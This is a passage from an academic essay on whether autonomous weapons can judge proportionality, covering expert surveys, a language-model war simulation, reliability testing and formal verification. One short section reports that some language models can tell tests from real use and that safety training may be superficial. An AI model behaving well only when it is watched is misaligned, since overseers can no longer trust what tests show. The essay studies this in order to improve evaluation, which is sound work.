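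This still leaves a lot open, as Gary Solis's case of a captain with two wounded men shows. Suppose an enemy machine gun in a farmhouse is keeping the medics away, and shelling the farmhouse would probably kill three civilians. If both men will certainly die without help, the exchange is two lives for three, which a rough ratio of one to one neither clearly permits nor clearly forbids. If each has an even chance of surviving without help, the expected exchange is one life for three. The captain may have no idea which is closer to the truth. Silencing the gun might also open the road for the rest of his company, but the ratio doesn't account for that advantage because nobody has expressed it in lives.

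Other writers reject the ratio itself. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that a state's duty to protect its own soldiers comes before its duty to civilians who are not under its control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should take as much care around enemy civilians as they would around their own. A programmer would have to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives differently depending on whether they followed Hurka, Kasher and Yadlin, or Margalit and Walzer.

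### A utilitarian measure

The lawyer Winter (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, hopes to derive a standard from utilitarianism. He considers proportionality a utilitarian idea because it requires, in his view, that the gain from an attack outweigh the harm. He would start from Jeremy Bentham's list of features that determine how much a pleasure or pain counts, which includes its intensity, duration, certainty and the number of people it affects. Winter wants officials, officers and programmers to give these features a military meaning and turn them into algorithms. He thinks this would be a chance to hold machines to tougher standards than the law now sets.

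Certainty and the number of people are easy to carry over, and the drone already uses both when it multiplies a 0.4 chance by four people. But Bentham could add everything up because everything he counted was pleasure or pain, and a destroyed launcher is neither. In a later article, which Heller (2023) quotes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Winter proposes to count the harm in lives lost and injuries caused, and the gain in lives saved and injuries prevented. If the launcher's next salvo would kill an expected two people in the town, the strike would save an expected two lives and take an expected 1.6, so it would pass the test.

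The method suits the launcher because its rockets are about to land on people. Heller objects that civilian harm and military advantage are often too dissimilar, for example when an army must weigh the loss of vital civilian infrastructure against destroying one tank and its crew of four. Someone would have to guess how many deaths the tank would eventually have caused, which depends on how the rest of the war goes.

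Winter's test is also stricter than the law. An attack expected to take 1.6 lives and save 1.5 would fail it, but few lawyers would call that harm "excessive". The stricter test may be an improvement, and a state could adopt it and check whether its drones complied. But anyone who rejected the test would have no reason to accept a drone's compliance with it as evidence of good judgement.

### Judgement without written rules

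The philosopher John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that no set of rules captures what a good person knows. However carefully someone writes the rules, there will be a case in which following them to the letter is plainly wrong. Suppose a programmer forbids a drone to fire whenever it expects two or more deaths. The drone then couldn't destroy a launcher that was about to hit a crowded hospital if three people were sheltering in a house beside the launcher. If the programmer adds an exception for hospitals, it will also apply when the launcher is aiming at a hospital that everyone has left. Biggar makes a similar point about war when he holds that no fixed number of deaths makes a strike proportionate.

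Purves, Jenkins and Strawser use this idea against autonomous weapons in their 2015 paper. They argue that if rules can't capture moral judgement, a robot can't reproduce it. They also argue that moral judgement requires something like moral imagination, or the ability to perceive a fact as a moral consideration, and they think robots cannot have such abilities even in principle.

McDowell's argument is about principles that a person could state and apply, so it doesn't show that no program could sort cases correctly. Modern systems don't depend on rules that anyone wrote. Nobody can write down rules for telling a cat from a fox in every photograph, yet a network trained on labelled photographs does it well. A trained network is still a program, so in a sense it is one enormous rule, but not one that a person could state and apply.

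Training, however, also requires agreed answers. The engineers could label the photographs because people agree about which ones show cats. To train the drone to recognise excessive harm, they would need thousands of attacks labelled "excessive" or "not excessive". McDowell thinks people of good judgement can see the right answer without a formula. If he is right, a panel of them could supply the labels, provided that they agreed with one another.

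### How far experts agree

In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested whether people agree on what counts as excessive harm. They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public. The detailed figures are in a Hebrew report by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*.

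No experiment can establish that a moral judgement is true, so the researchers measured the reliability of such judgements in three ways. They tested whether people with the same information agreed, whether people took the target's military value into account, and whether people resisted irrelevant influences. Agreement is necessary for reliability but not sufficient, since experts may all make the same mistake.

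Each participant read two scenarios. In both, state B has invaded state A without justification, and two weeks of fighting have killed many people on both sides. In one scenario, A can strike B's military headquarters, which would considerably damage B's ability to run the war. In the other, A can strike a fairly small air base, one of B's three. Both targets are close to a densely populated area, and the opportunity will probably be gone by the next day. The researchers stipulated that no attack causing less harm would bring the same advantage, so that participants would not confuse proportionality with necessity.

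Participants first said whether the target was legitimate, leaving civilian harm aside. Those who said yes could answer that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, almost regardless of how many civilians it killed, or up to a number of civilian deaths that they wrote in. They could also say they had no reasoned answer. To test for bias, the researchers varied the order of the targets and whether the attack was in the past or the future. Some versions also mentioned 30 civilian deaths, to see whether this "anchor" would shift people's own numbers towards 30.

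Both expert groups seemed to understand the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public, who split fairly evenly between each extreme and naming a number. On average, academics and officers also allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, while the public showed no clear difference. This fits *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016), an earlier experiment on targeted killings in which the judgements of 331 legal experts varied with relevant facts.

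But the experts did not agree on how many deaths were too many. The table gives the highest number of civilian deaths that participants who named a number would allow.

| | Academics | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters, middle half of answers | 50–500 | 30–200 | 10–100 |
| Air base, median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base, middle half of answers | 15–100 | 20–100 | 12–100 |

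The means are of little use because a few people wrote enormous numbers. The officers' mean for the headquarters was 11,448, but their median was 50.

These answers provide a partial standard for testing a machine. More than three quarters of the academics who named a number would allow a strike on the headquarters that would kill ten people, and more than three quarters would forbid one that would kill a thousand. Between 50 and 500 deaths, at least a quarter of them disagree with the rest. At least a quarter would therefore agree with a machine that approved the strike at 200 deaths, and at least a quarter with one that refused it at 60. Statman and colleagues conclude that experts can reliably recognise only the extreme cases, and that most real attacks fall between those extremes.

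The researchers proposed a practical threshold for agreement, which is that the middle half of the answers should span no more than the median. The academics' answers for the headquarters had a span of 450 and a median of 125, a ratio of 3.6. When the experts were divided by nationality, every group's ratio was still above 1. The lowest was 1.15, for academics from outside the United States judging the headquarters, and the highest was 5.43, for American officers judging the same target. Neither academic discipline nor combat experience made much difference. But Americans allowed more deaths than the others and agreed less among themselves, even though American and Israeli officers learn the same rule.

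The results on bias are weaker. The researchers found no effect on officers but report that academics and the public were each influenced by at least one irrelevant factor. In their regressions, the only factors to reach even the lenient 10 per cent level of statistical significance were the order of the targets, for academics, and the timing of the attack, for the public. The anchor did not reach that level in either group.

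The experiment may overstate a real moral disagreement. Only 66 of the academics, 99 of the officers and 196 members of the public named a number for the headquarters. The legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer, in a reply printed with the 2019 report, suggests that participants differed partly over how much the attack would achieve. The scenario leaves this open, so two people who would accept the same number of civilian deaths for the same military gain could write 50 and 500. Officers planning a real attack could narrow that gap by discussing the evidence. But Kremnitzer also blames the vagueness of the rule and a clash of moral intuitions, since some people oppose any such killing and others would accept any number of deaths for a large enough gain. Better intelligence would not resolve either problem.

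### Precautions, staged trials and virtue

Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar who replied to the report, mentions the view that the law's drafters never meant to set a number and left "excessive" vague on purpose, and that the rule protects civilians mainly by making commanders take care. Commanders must gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, warn civilians where possible, leave the decision to whoever knows most about the attack's effects, and investigate afterwards. Cohen adds that international courts have convicted few people over disproportionate attacks, and that in every case the attackers had also failed to take precautions.

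Inspectors could test a drone against most of this list by checking whether it looked again before firing, considered the smaller warhead, and kept the data that an investigation would need. But in the experiment no less harmful attack was available, which also happens in real wars. If a drone has taken every precaution and still expects thirty deaths, the list doesn't help it decide whether thirty is too many.

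Kremnitzer would make the weighing less vague by permitting an attack only if its realistic advantage was significantly more important than the harm. He also asks commanders to consider how many deaths among their own civilians they would accept as justified if the enemy attacked for a similar advantage. Since there is hardly any case law, he suggests staged trials in front of experienced commanders, lawyers and judges. Over time, their verdicts could provide reference answers for testing. The panel would be creating a standard rather than discovering one, as ordinary courts also do when they interpret a vague rule.

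The philosophical follow-up to the experiment, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), takes the disagreement as a reason to doubt that experts can give practical guidance at all. It proposes viewing proportionality through virtue ethics, a family of theories in which the right act is, roughly, what a person with the relevant virtues would do. Applied to the headquarters, this would shift attention from whether 125 deaths are too many to whether the officer looked honestly at the evidence and took the deaths seriously, as a just and humane person would. Two good officers could then reach different verdicts without either violating the principle of proportionality.

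The view that no number is correct supports the first premise, that acceptable results are not enough. On that view, a good proportionality judgement can't consist of finding the right number, and the obvious thing left to assess is the quality of the officer's thinking. A machine that always returned the experts' median would do so without having thought about anyone's life.

The support is limited, though. A principle that lets one decent officer stop at 30 deaths and another at 500 gives little protection to civilians living beside the headquarters. Someone also has to recognise the virtuous officers, largely by their conduct, such as the alternatives they try and the changes that make them hold fire. A machine could do those things too. A defender of the virtue account would have to say that the same conduct is not enough without the character behind it. That is close to the requirement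 to act for the right reasons, and the unmoved soldier is a problem for both.

### Language models in a simulated war

Researchers who test AI systems on military decisions also lack an agreed standard for judging the answers. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with the language models Llama 3.1 (Meta), GPT-4o (OpenAI) and Gemini 2.5 (Google). In each simulation, one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Drinkall set 30 simulations in each of three regions, the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

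Half of the actions were attacks, five each on military, civilian and "dual-use" targets. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians and may be lawful to attack. Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets and gave each target an expected number of deaths, the average from three historical attacks. The number was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. He modelled this measure on a figure the US military uses to decide who must approve an attack. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike with an expected 30 civilian deaths reportedly needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President.

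| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The last two rows cover strikes on civilian and dual-use targets only. Llama 3.1 struck at least one civilian target in about two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. The number of civilian targets struck differed significantly only between Llama and Gemini, and the models did not differ reliably in their dual-use strikes. The region had little effect on the harm the models tolerated. All three tolerated more harm as the war went on, and the overall average rose from 16.5 expected deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in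 the last five.

Newer models have since replaced all three, so these numbers can't be assumed to describe current ones. Drinkall also accepts that offering so many attack options may have encouraged aggression, and that the death figures ignore details such as the time of day, so a strike on a deserted station at three in the morning still counts as 30 deaths.

The benchmark has correct answers for distinction, because attacking a refugee camp is always wrong, but not for proportionality, because the death figures leave out what each attack achieved. A model that bombs a bridge for no purpose scores 5, although all five deaths are excessive. Another that bombs a railway station to halt an invasion scores 30, although its attack may be proportionate. Drinkall offers the figures only for comparing the models with each other, not with correct answers.

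Engineers could use the method of Statman and colleagues to test a model without knowing how many deaths would be acceptable. They could give it the headquarters and air base scenarios, change their order, and mention 30 deaths in some versions. A model that allowed more deaths for the air base, or doubled its answer when the order changed, would be judging badly whatever the correct number was. So would a model that accepted 40 deaths to destroy the air base but refused an otherwise identical attack that would cause 30. A model could pass all these checks and still be far too permissive, because multiplying every answer by ten would leave most of the comparisons unchanged.

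### Comparing machines with people

If experts can't agree on what harm is excessive, it may seem unfair to expect an autonomous weapon to judge it better than they do. Heller thinks critics compare these weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons clearly and stays calm. He concedes that assessing military advantage and deciding whether harm is excessive will be difficult for machines, but sees no reason to believe soldiers are any better at it. Soldiers often decide in a hurry or from far away, and civilians may walk into the target area during the fifteen minutes a cruise missile can take to arrive.

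Heller expects machines to gain an advantage through precision, because a more accurate weapon harms fewer bystanders and so leaves less harm to weigh. He also thinks proportionality would be easy to judge for a target as valuable as Osama bin Laden, since only massive harm would be excessive.

The experiment supports him about people but not about valuable targets. The academics disagreed more about the headquarters than about the less valuable air base, with ratios of 3.6 and 1.7 respectively. People may all agree that massive harm would be excessive but disagree about whether 200 deaths are massive. Precision helps by making the judgement necessary less often, but it doesn't make the machine better at it. Even with the drone's small warhead, a strike on the launcher would cause an expected 0.32 deaths, and the drone would have to decide whether to accept them.

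In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) doubts that human and machine targeting errors can be compared. Statistics on human errors are lacking, so there is no baseline for claiming that machines make fewer. Human and machine errors are also becoming hard to separate. Bo cites a +972 report on Lavender, a system that marked people as targets. One source said staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. If such a strike kills the wrong family, both the software and the person who approved it have failed.

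Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, use Heller's complaint against him. They accept that real soldiers are flawed but say he compares them with an imagined machine. Existing systems often rely on incomplete or incorrect data, and armies value them for their speed, with officers approving as many as 80 targets in an hour. This is a fair objection to deploying such weapons now, but a weaker one to Heller's main claim, which is about what machines will eventually do.

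Schwarz and Renic also argue that people made the laws of war for people, whom they knew to be fallible. The law can leave "excessive" vague partly because it addresses commanders who can explain their decisions and be held to account for them. The uneven way commanders use this freedom does not justify giving it to a device as well.

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood would compare people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones, rather than compare the machine alone with a person. How well an autonomous weapon works depends on who prepares it and where they send it, just as a rifle jams less often for a marine who keeps the sand out of it. Wood is writing about distinction, but the proposal is at least as useful for proportionality, because it can sometimes be applied without an agreed rate for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

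Suppose that over a month, units with artillery destroy 20 launchers and kill 30 civilians, while similar units with drones also destroy 20 launchers but kill 12 civilians. The drone units did better, however much a launcher is worth. If the drone units had instead destroyed 26 launchers and killed 36 civilians, whether they did better would depend on whether destroying six more launchers was worth six more civilian deaths. The first result is clear, but it does not establish that any particular drone strike was proportionate, since both groups may have killed too many people.

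Where experts disagree, then, nobody can call the drone's answer a mistake merely because some of them would have answered differently. But while some officers are strict and others lenient, a single program applies the same threshold at every house. This has an advantage, because two families in identical houses get the same treatment, whereas at present their lives may depend on which officer is on duty. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and the academics' answers for the headquarters range from 50 to 500. If engineers trained the drone on American officers' answers, it would probably accept more civilian deaths than if they had used Israeli officers' answers, and the commander who launched it might never learn that anyone had made that choice.

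## What testing and formal verification can establish

Once someone has chosen the drone's threshold, the commander needs to know how reliably the drone will keep to it. Armies answer similar questions about ordinary weapons by testing them. For example, they measure a bomb's accuracy by the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the bombs land. Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, puts this radius at roughly 1,200 feet for American bombing in the Second World War and 25 feet for laser-guided bombs in the Vietnam War. A commander can learn a lot from such tests because anyone can measure the distance from a crater to the aim point.

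According to the sixth premise, a test record can't establish as much about proportionality judgements. This is partly because people disagree over the right answers, but testing would have limits even if everyone agreed.

### The number of trials

Suppose every test case has a known right answer, and the drone gets each case wrong with probability p. It then gets one case right with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, the drone has about a 90 per cent chance of getting 100 cases right, so a flawless run of 100 says very little. Engineers want a run so long that a drone this bad would complete it without a mistake at most 5 times in 100:

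(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need 2,995 trials without an error. For 1 in 10,000, they need 29,956. As a rule of thumb, they need about 3/p error-free trials, where p is the error rate.

After 2,995 trials without an error, a statistician would say with 95 per cent confidence that the drone's error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The 95 per cent describes the test rather than the drone, and means that a drone with a higher error rate would make at least one mistake in at least 95 of every 100 tests of this length.

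If the drone makes one mistake, the engineers need about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim. If they correct the fault instead, they have a new program, and the correction may have introduced another fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that running the program for a long time again seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. In their data from a command and control system, the returns from testing diminished. Testers had to run the system nearly twelve times as long to increase the average time between failures less than fourfold.

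Aviation shows how long such tests can take. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. Running ten thousand copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

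The drone may not need to be nearly that reliable. An army might accept one wrong judgement in 1,000 if its officers did no better, although nobody has statistics on how well officers do. The drone also makes far fewer decisions than flight software, which may handle ten inputs a second. A computer that could simulate each launcher case in a tenth of a second would finish all 29,956 in about 50 minutes.

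But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each answer is right. If five officers each spend half an hour on every case, marking 29,956 cases takes about 75,000 hours, or some forty years of full-time work for one officer. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and observed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. Other doubts then become more important, such as whether testers can trust the answer key.

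Armies don't put officers through 2,995 trials, and a calculation by Littlewood and Strigini helps to explain why this can be reasonable. If a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should give it only an even chance of running for that long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 9,000 is 1,000/10,000, or 10 per cent. Anyone who draws a much stronger conclusion from the same test must have had good reason to trust the program beforehand. Examiners have good reason to trust their tests of an officer because they already know a lot about people. Evidence about the drone's internal workings might give them some reason to trust their tests of it too.

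### Differences between tests and war

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that a mistake in one case doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. Suppose engineers build 30 simulated villages and run 100 attacks in each. Whatever confuses the drone, such as an unfamiliar kind of roof, may affect every attack in a village or none. In that case the 3,000 attacks amount to only 30 independent trials, and a flawless record shows only that the error rate is below about 9.5 per cent.

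Mistakes are even less likely to be independent in war. An enemy who discovers that a certain kind of tarpaulin hides people from the drone will hang one over every yard with a launcher.

The formula also holds only if the test cases resemble those the drone will meet. Suppose the drone is wrong once in 10,000 ordinary cases, but one time in five when people are queueing for food beside the launcher. If such queues appear in one test case in 1,000, the error rate in testing is about 3 in 10,000, and the drone has about a 41 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a mistake. If the enemy then starts parking half its launchers beside queues, the error rate rises to about 1 in 10, and the statistician's claim, which covered only cases like those in the test, no longer applies.

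Engineers can hire people to play the enemy and look for such weaknesses. This is well worth doing, but it doesn't provide an error rate for the war. If the hired team fools the drone in 30 attempts out of 200, the real enemy may still succeed more or less often. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that even operating systems were much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody could use tests in one setting to predict reliability in another. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies of autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2023, similarly concludes that even a strong framework for reliability can't fully assure how a weapon will perform in operations, because its parts interact unpredictably and it meets situations nobody expected.

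Chapa wants armies to teach commanders how deep learning works, so that they can recognise the conditions in which a system is likely to fail. He thinks practice with the system isn't enough, because someone can become skilled at using it without understanding how it works. Wood's advice to handlers is almost the opposite, since it puts familiarity before transparency. The two kinds of knowledge would probably work best together. A commander who understood deep learning might suspect that the tarpaulin was a problem, and a handler could test whether it was. Both would help a commander decide where to launch the drone, but neither would help once the drone is out of contact above a house.

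### Marking against a disputed key

The calculations so far assumed a perfect answer key. Suppose instead that a panel of officers has marked each case "fire" or "hold fire", and that the panel is wrong in a fraction e of cases. The drone disagrees with the key if the drone is wrong and the key right, which has probability p(1 − e), or if the drone is right and the key wrong, which has probability e(1 − p). When both are wrong they agree, because there are only two possible answers. Adding the two probabilities gives

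observed disagreement = p + e − 2pe

If the key is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the drone in 2 per cent, they disagree in 0.02 + 0.10 − 0.004 = 0.116, or 11.6 per cent, of cases. The testers see only this rate of disagreement. To work out the drone's error rate from it, they have to know the key's error rate, and a small change in that figure greatly changes the result.

| If the key's error rate is | a disagreement of 11.6% means the drone's error rate is |
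|---|---|
| 8% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 11.6% | 0% |

If the answer key were wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the drone and the key would disagree in about 347 of 2,995 test cases. The drone would be wrong in about 54 of these and the key in the other 293. In about six more cases both would be wrong, and nobody would notice. Even a perfect drone would appear to make about 300 mistakes, so the testers could never get the error-free run that the trial formula requires.

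Evaluators can estimate the key's error rate by asking a second panel to mark the same cases. If each panel is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, independently of the other, they will disagree in 18 per cent of them. If each is wrong in 8 per cent, they will disagree in about 15 per cent. But officers who went to the same staff college are likely to make the same mistakes, so the panels will disagree less often and the estimated error rate will be too low.

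The drone may also share those mistakes. If engineers trained it on the first panel's answers and it learned to copy them exactly, it would never disagree with the key, although both would be wrong in one case in ten. The formula doesn't apply here, because it assumes the drone's errors are independent of the key's.

All of this also assumes that each case has a right answer. In the experiment by Statman and colleagues, the middle half of the academics' limits for the headquarters ranged from 50 to 500 deaths. If there is no fact about who was right, the panel's answer key has no error rate in that range, and adding officers or deliberating longer won't change that.

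Testers can still use cases on which nearly everyone agrees. If a drone held fire in all of 2,995 varied cases where an attack would be grossly excessive, that would be valuable evidence, at least for conditions like those in the test. A drone that never fired would also pass, so the test needs cases where an attack is clearly proportionate too. But such a test leaves out the hard cases, and the drone above the launcher may well face one.

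### Changing one fact at a time

Testers can sometimes assess the drone without an answer key by looking at how its decision changes. Officers may disagree about whether destroying the launcher is worth endangering four people, but they all accept that endangering forty is harder to justify. So the testers run the case with four people in the house and again with forty, changing nothing else. If the drone holds fire with four and attacks with forty, it is judging badly, wherever the right threshold lies.

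Testers can also replace the working launcher with a burnt-out wreck. Destroying a wreck gains nothing, so a drone that attacks it despite the danger to the family may be responding to the target's shape rather than its military value.

Passing these tests doesn't establish that a system weighs harm to civilians. A drone that holds fire when forty people are present may be reacting to warm shapes rather than civilians. Testers could check this by substituting forty sheep, or forty enemy soldiers, who ought to make the attack more attractive. The limited classifier, which attacks only if it predicts fewer than two deaths, also passes. If there is a 0.4 chance that everyone in the house dies, it predicts 1.6 deaths for four people and attacks, but predicts 16 for forty and holds fire. Below its limit, the number of predicted deaths doesn't affect its decision.

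To find out whether a drone weighs harm against advantage, testers have to vary both. They could add people to the house one at a time until the drone stops attacking, then repeat the test with a launcher twice as valuable, perhaps because it covers the only bridge out of the town. The table compares the limited classifier with two drones that count 12 points for the ordinary launcher and 24 for the one at the bridge. One drone subtracts 5 points for each expected death. The other subtracts only 0.5 because an engineer mistyped the number. Each has only the large warhead.

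| | Most people in the house at which it still attacks, ordinary launcher | Most people, launcher at the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Limited classifier | 4 | 4 |
| Drone, 5 points per death | 5 | 11 |
| Drone, 0.5 points per death | 59 | 119 |

The limited classifier stops at the same number both times, so it isn't weighing anything. Both drones accept about twice as much harm for twice the advantage. If they did the same in varied settings, and the tests with sheep and soldiers had ruled out simpler explanations, this would be good evidence that civilian harm carries weight in their decisions. That would satisfy the weaker reading of the first premise, on which a decision need only respond to harm, but not the stronger reading, on which the decision must come from concern for the victims, since Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's unmoved soldier would pass all these tests.

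The tests also can't show that the drone gives harm enough weight. The drone with the typing error responds in the right direction and by the right factor, but would still kill an expected 23.6 people to destroy one ordinary launcher. Most officers would call that excessive, but they would be judging how much harm is too much, and tests of direction were meant to avoid relying on that judgement.

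### Whether good behaviour carries over

A system that learned its values in training may behave well in tests and differently in unfamiliar situations, as the CoinRun player did once researchers moved the coin. Chapa explains that a deep-learning system may give weight to different patterns than a person would, which can produce surprising results on new data. Cools and Maathuis call such systems brittle because they may struggle with tasks only slightly different from those their designers planned for. Summerfield and colleagues warn that the safety training developers give language models may be partial, superficial or easy to reverse, so a system's restraint could be brittle too.

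If developers trained a drone on cases that resembled a published test, its score might rise without any improvement in its conduct elsewhere. A high score would then be weak evidence of how it would act in new cases. Testers would need to keep some cases secret and include kinds of situations that the developers hadn't prepared it for.

Summerfield and colleagues report that some language models can distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore not behave well outside it.

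### What a proof covers

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes formal verification as assessing whether a specification, written in formal logic, is true of a system. Unlike testing, it doesn't depend on samples. Engineers can try to derive the specification from a logical description of the system. More often they use model checking, in which a program examines every possible run of a model of the system. Some checkers examine every run of the actual program instead.

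Suppose the limited classifier records whether it has recognised a launcher, whether it predicts fewer than two deaths, and whether its operators have authorised attacks in the area. Its specification is that it never fires unless all three answers are "yes". Three yes-or-no answers have only eight combinations, so the checker can try them all. Real programs have far more states, but a successful check still covers every one. The result therefore has no margin of error, and the enemy can't get around it by choosing unusual cases.

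But the second fact is only the software's prediction. If eight people are in the yard and the software counts four, it predicts 1.6 deaths instead of 3.2. The weapon fires, as the specification allows, and the proof remains correct. Engineers can't prove that the software counts people correctly in every picture, because a proof needs a specification and nobody can write down in logic which patterns of pixels show a person.

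Littlewood and Strigini see two problems with proofs. Proofs can contain mistakes, though better techniques should make these much rarer. The more fundamental problem, in their view, is that a proof is about a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not the product in the real world. Writing again in 2011, they complained that nobody was collecting evidence of how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

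Verification also has a theoretical limit. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) gives a theorem that no single procedure can determine, for every agent and every non-trivial set of rules, whether the agent will obey the rules. But engineers don't need to verify every conceivable agent. They can design a particular weapon so that a checker can handle it, as the limited classifier's eight combinations show.

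### Verifying a weapon's choices

The ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed for autonomous weapons, shows what engineers might specify. It is a separate piece of software between the part of the weapon that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out, and is named after the governor that kept steam engines within safe speeds. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, note that it is generally credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

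Before the weapon can fire, the governor turns the weapon's data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a hospital", and checks them against a list of prohibitions. It vetoes any attack that would break a prohibition or that the weapon's orders don't require. If it doesn't veto the attack, it searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least civilian harm.

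In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor stopped the attack because the rules prohibited strikes near cultural landmarks, which included the cemetery. In another, an enemy convoy stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill whoever was in the taxi.

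Arkin and colleagues' governor used a table to determine whether civilian harm was excessive. The table ranked the military necessity of destroying a target from 1 to 5 and civilian harm as none, low, medium or high. The most harm it allowed was none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5, so no harm counted as excessive at level 5. Arkin and colleagues invented these entries for the demonstration. Engineers could probably prove that a governor always follows such a table, but the proof would be the same whether the table was cautious or reckless.

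The governor also depends on the weapon to tell combatants from civilians accurately and to estimate its own uncertainty reliably. Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies supplied this information in advance.

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) reports the verification of ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft in emergencies. A separate planner proposed plans and labelled each with the principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people" or a rule of the air. ETHAN then chose a plan according to a policy that ranked the violations. Model checking showed that whenever ETHAN chose a plan that violated a principle, every other available plan was worse according to the policy.

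ETHAN's design represents beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly, in a programming tradition that draws on Bratman's account of intention. A checker can therefore verify what such a program attempts and which beliefs lead to the attempt, so the part of the system that makes the choice is largely transparent. The proof depends only on how the program uses these representations, so a critic can accept it while doubting that the program has real intentions.

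In the launcher case, a planner might propose the large warhead, the small warhead or holding fire, and label each with its expected deaths. The proof would guarantee that the drone chose whichever plan the policy ranked best, but not that the labels were right or that the planner had proposed every available option. If waiting thirty seconds would let the family leave, but the planner never proposes waiting, the drone can attack without violating its specification. Walzer's double intention requires soldiers to look for safer alternatives, but Dennis and Fisher found that most of the systems they surveyed could only veto or rank the options they received.

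They also found that researchers had paid little attention to how such systems get their evidence. Most case studies used very simple methods or took the information from an outside source. Researchers have continued to work on the reasoning itself. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a method by Ghosh and Smith that classifies a machine's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and checks its behaviour as its surroundings change. Their case study was also an unmanned aircraft.

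### Double effect in logic

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) express the doctrine in a formal logic that can represent what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. They keep the doctrine's usual conditions but make two of them more exact. The net value of the effects must be greater than a threshold, γ, and the agent must intend at least one good effect and no bad ones. They would like to add that the agent must regret having to act, but they leave this out because it requires reasoning about situations that didn't occur, which is hard to automate.

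The program tests whether a harm is a means to the good effect by deleting every statement that mentions the things involved in the harm and checking whether the good effect still follows. When the bystander diverts the trolley, the people it would have hit still survive if the program deletes the man it kills. When she pushes a man in front of the trolley, nothing stops it once he is deleted, so his death was a means to saving the others. Each of these checks took half a second or less. The strike on the launcher would pass this test, because the missile destroys the launcher whether or not anyone is in the house.

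The program checks proportionality by comparing a total of values that the programmers have supplied with a threshold, γ. The strike with the large warhead scores 12 − 8 = 4, so it meets the condition if γ is 3 but not if γ is 5. The logic can't determine which value of γ is right. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also say that their version can't handle uncertainty, so someone would first have to turn the 0.4 chance of killing four people into a fixed value.

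The program also requires the agent's intentions as input. In the trolley simulations, the programmers stated that the agent ought to save the people on the track, and the logic derived its intention from that. For other systems, someone would have to find out what the system intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that complete black boxes are impossible to verify, since a verifier would have to trust the system's own report of its intentions. They imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with double effect.

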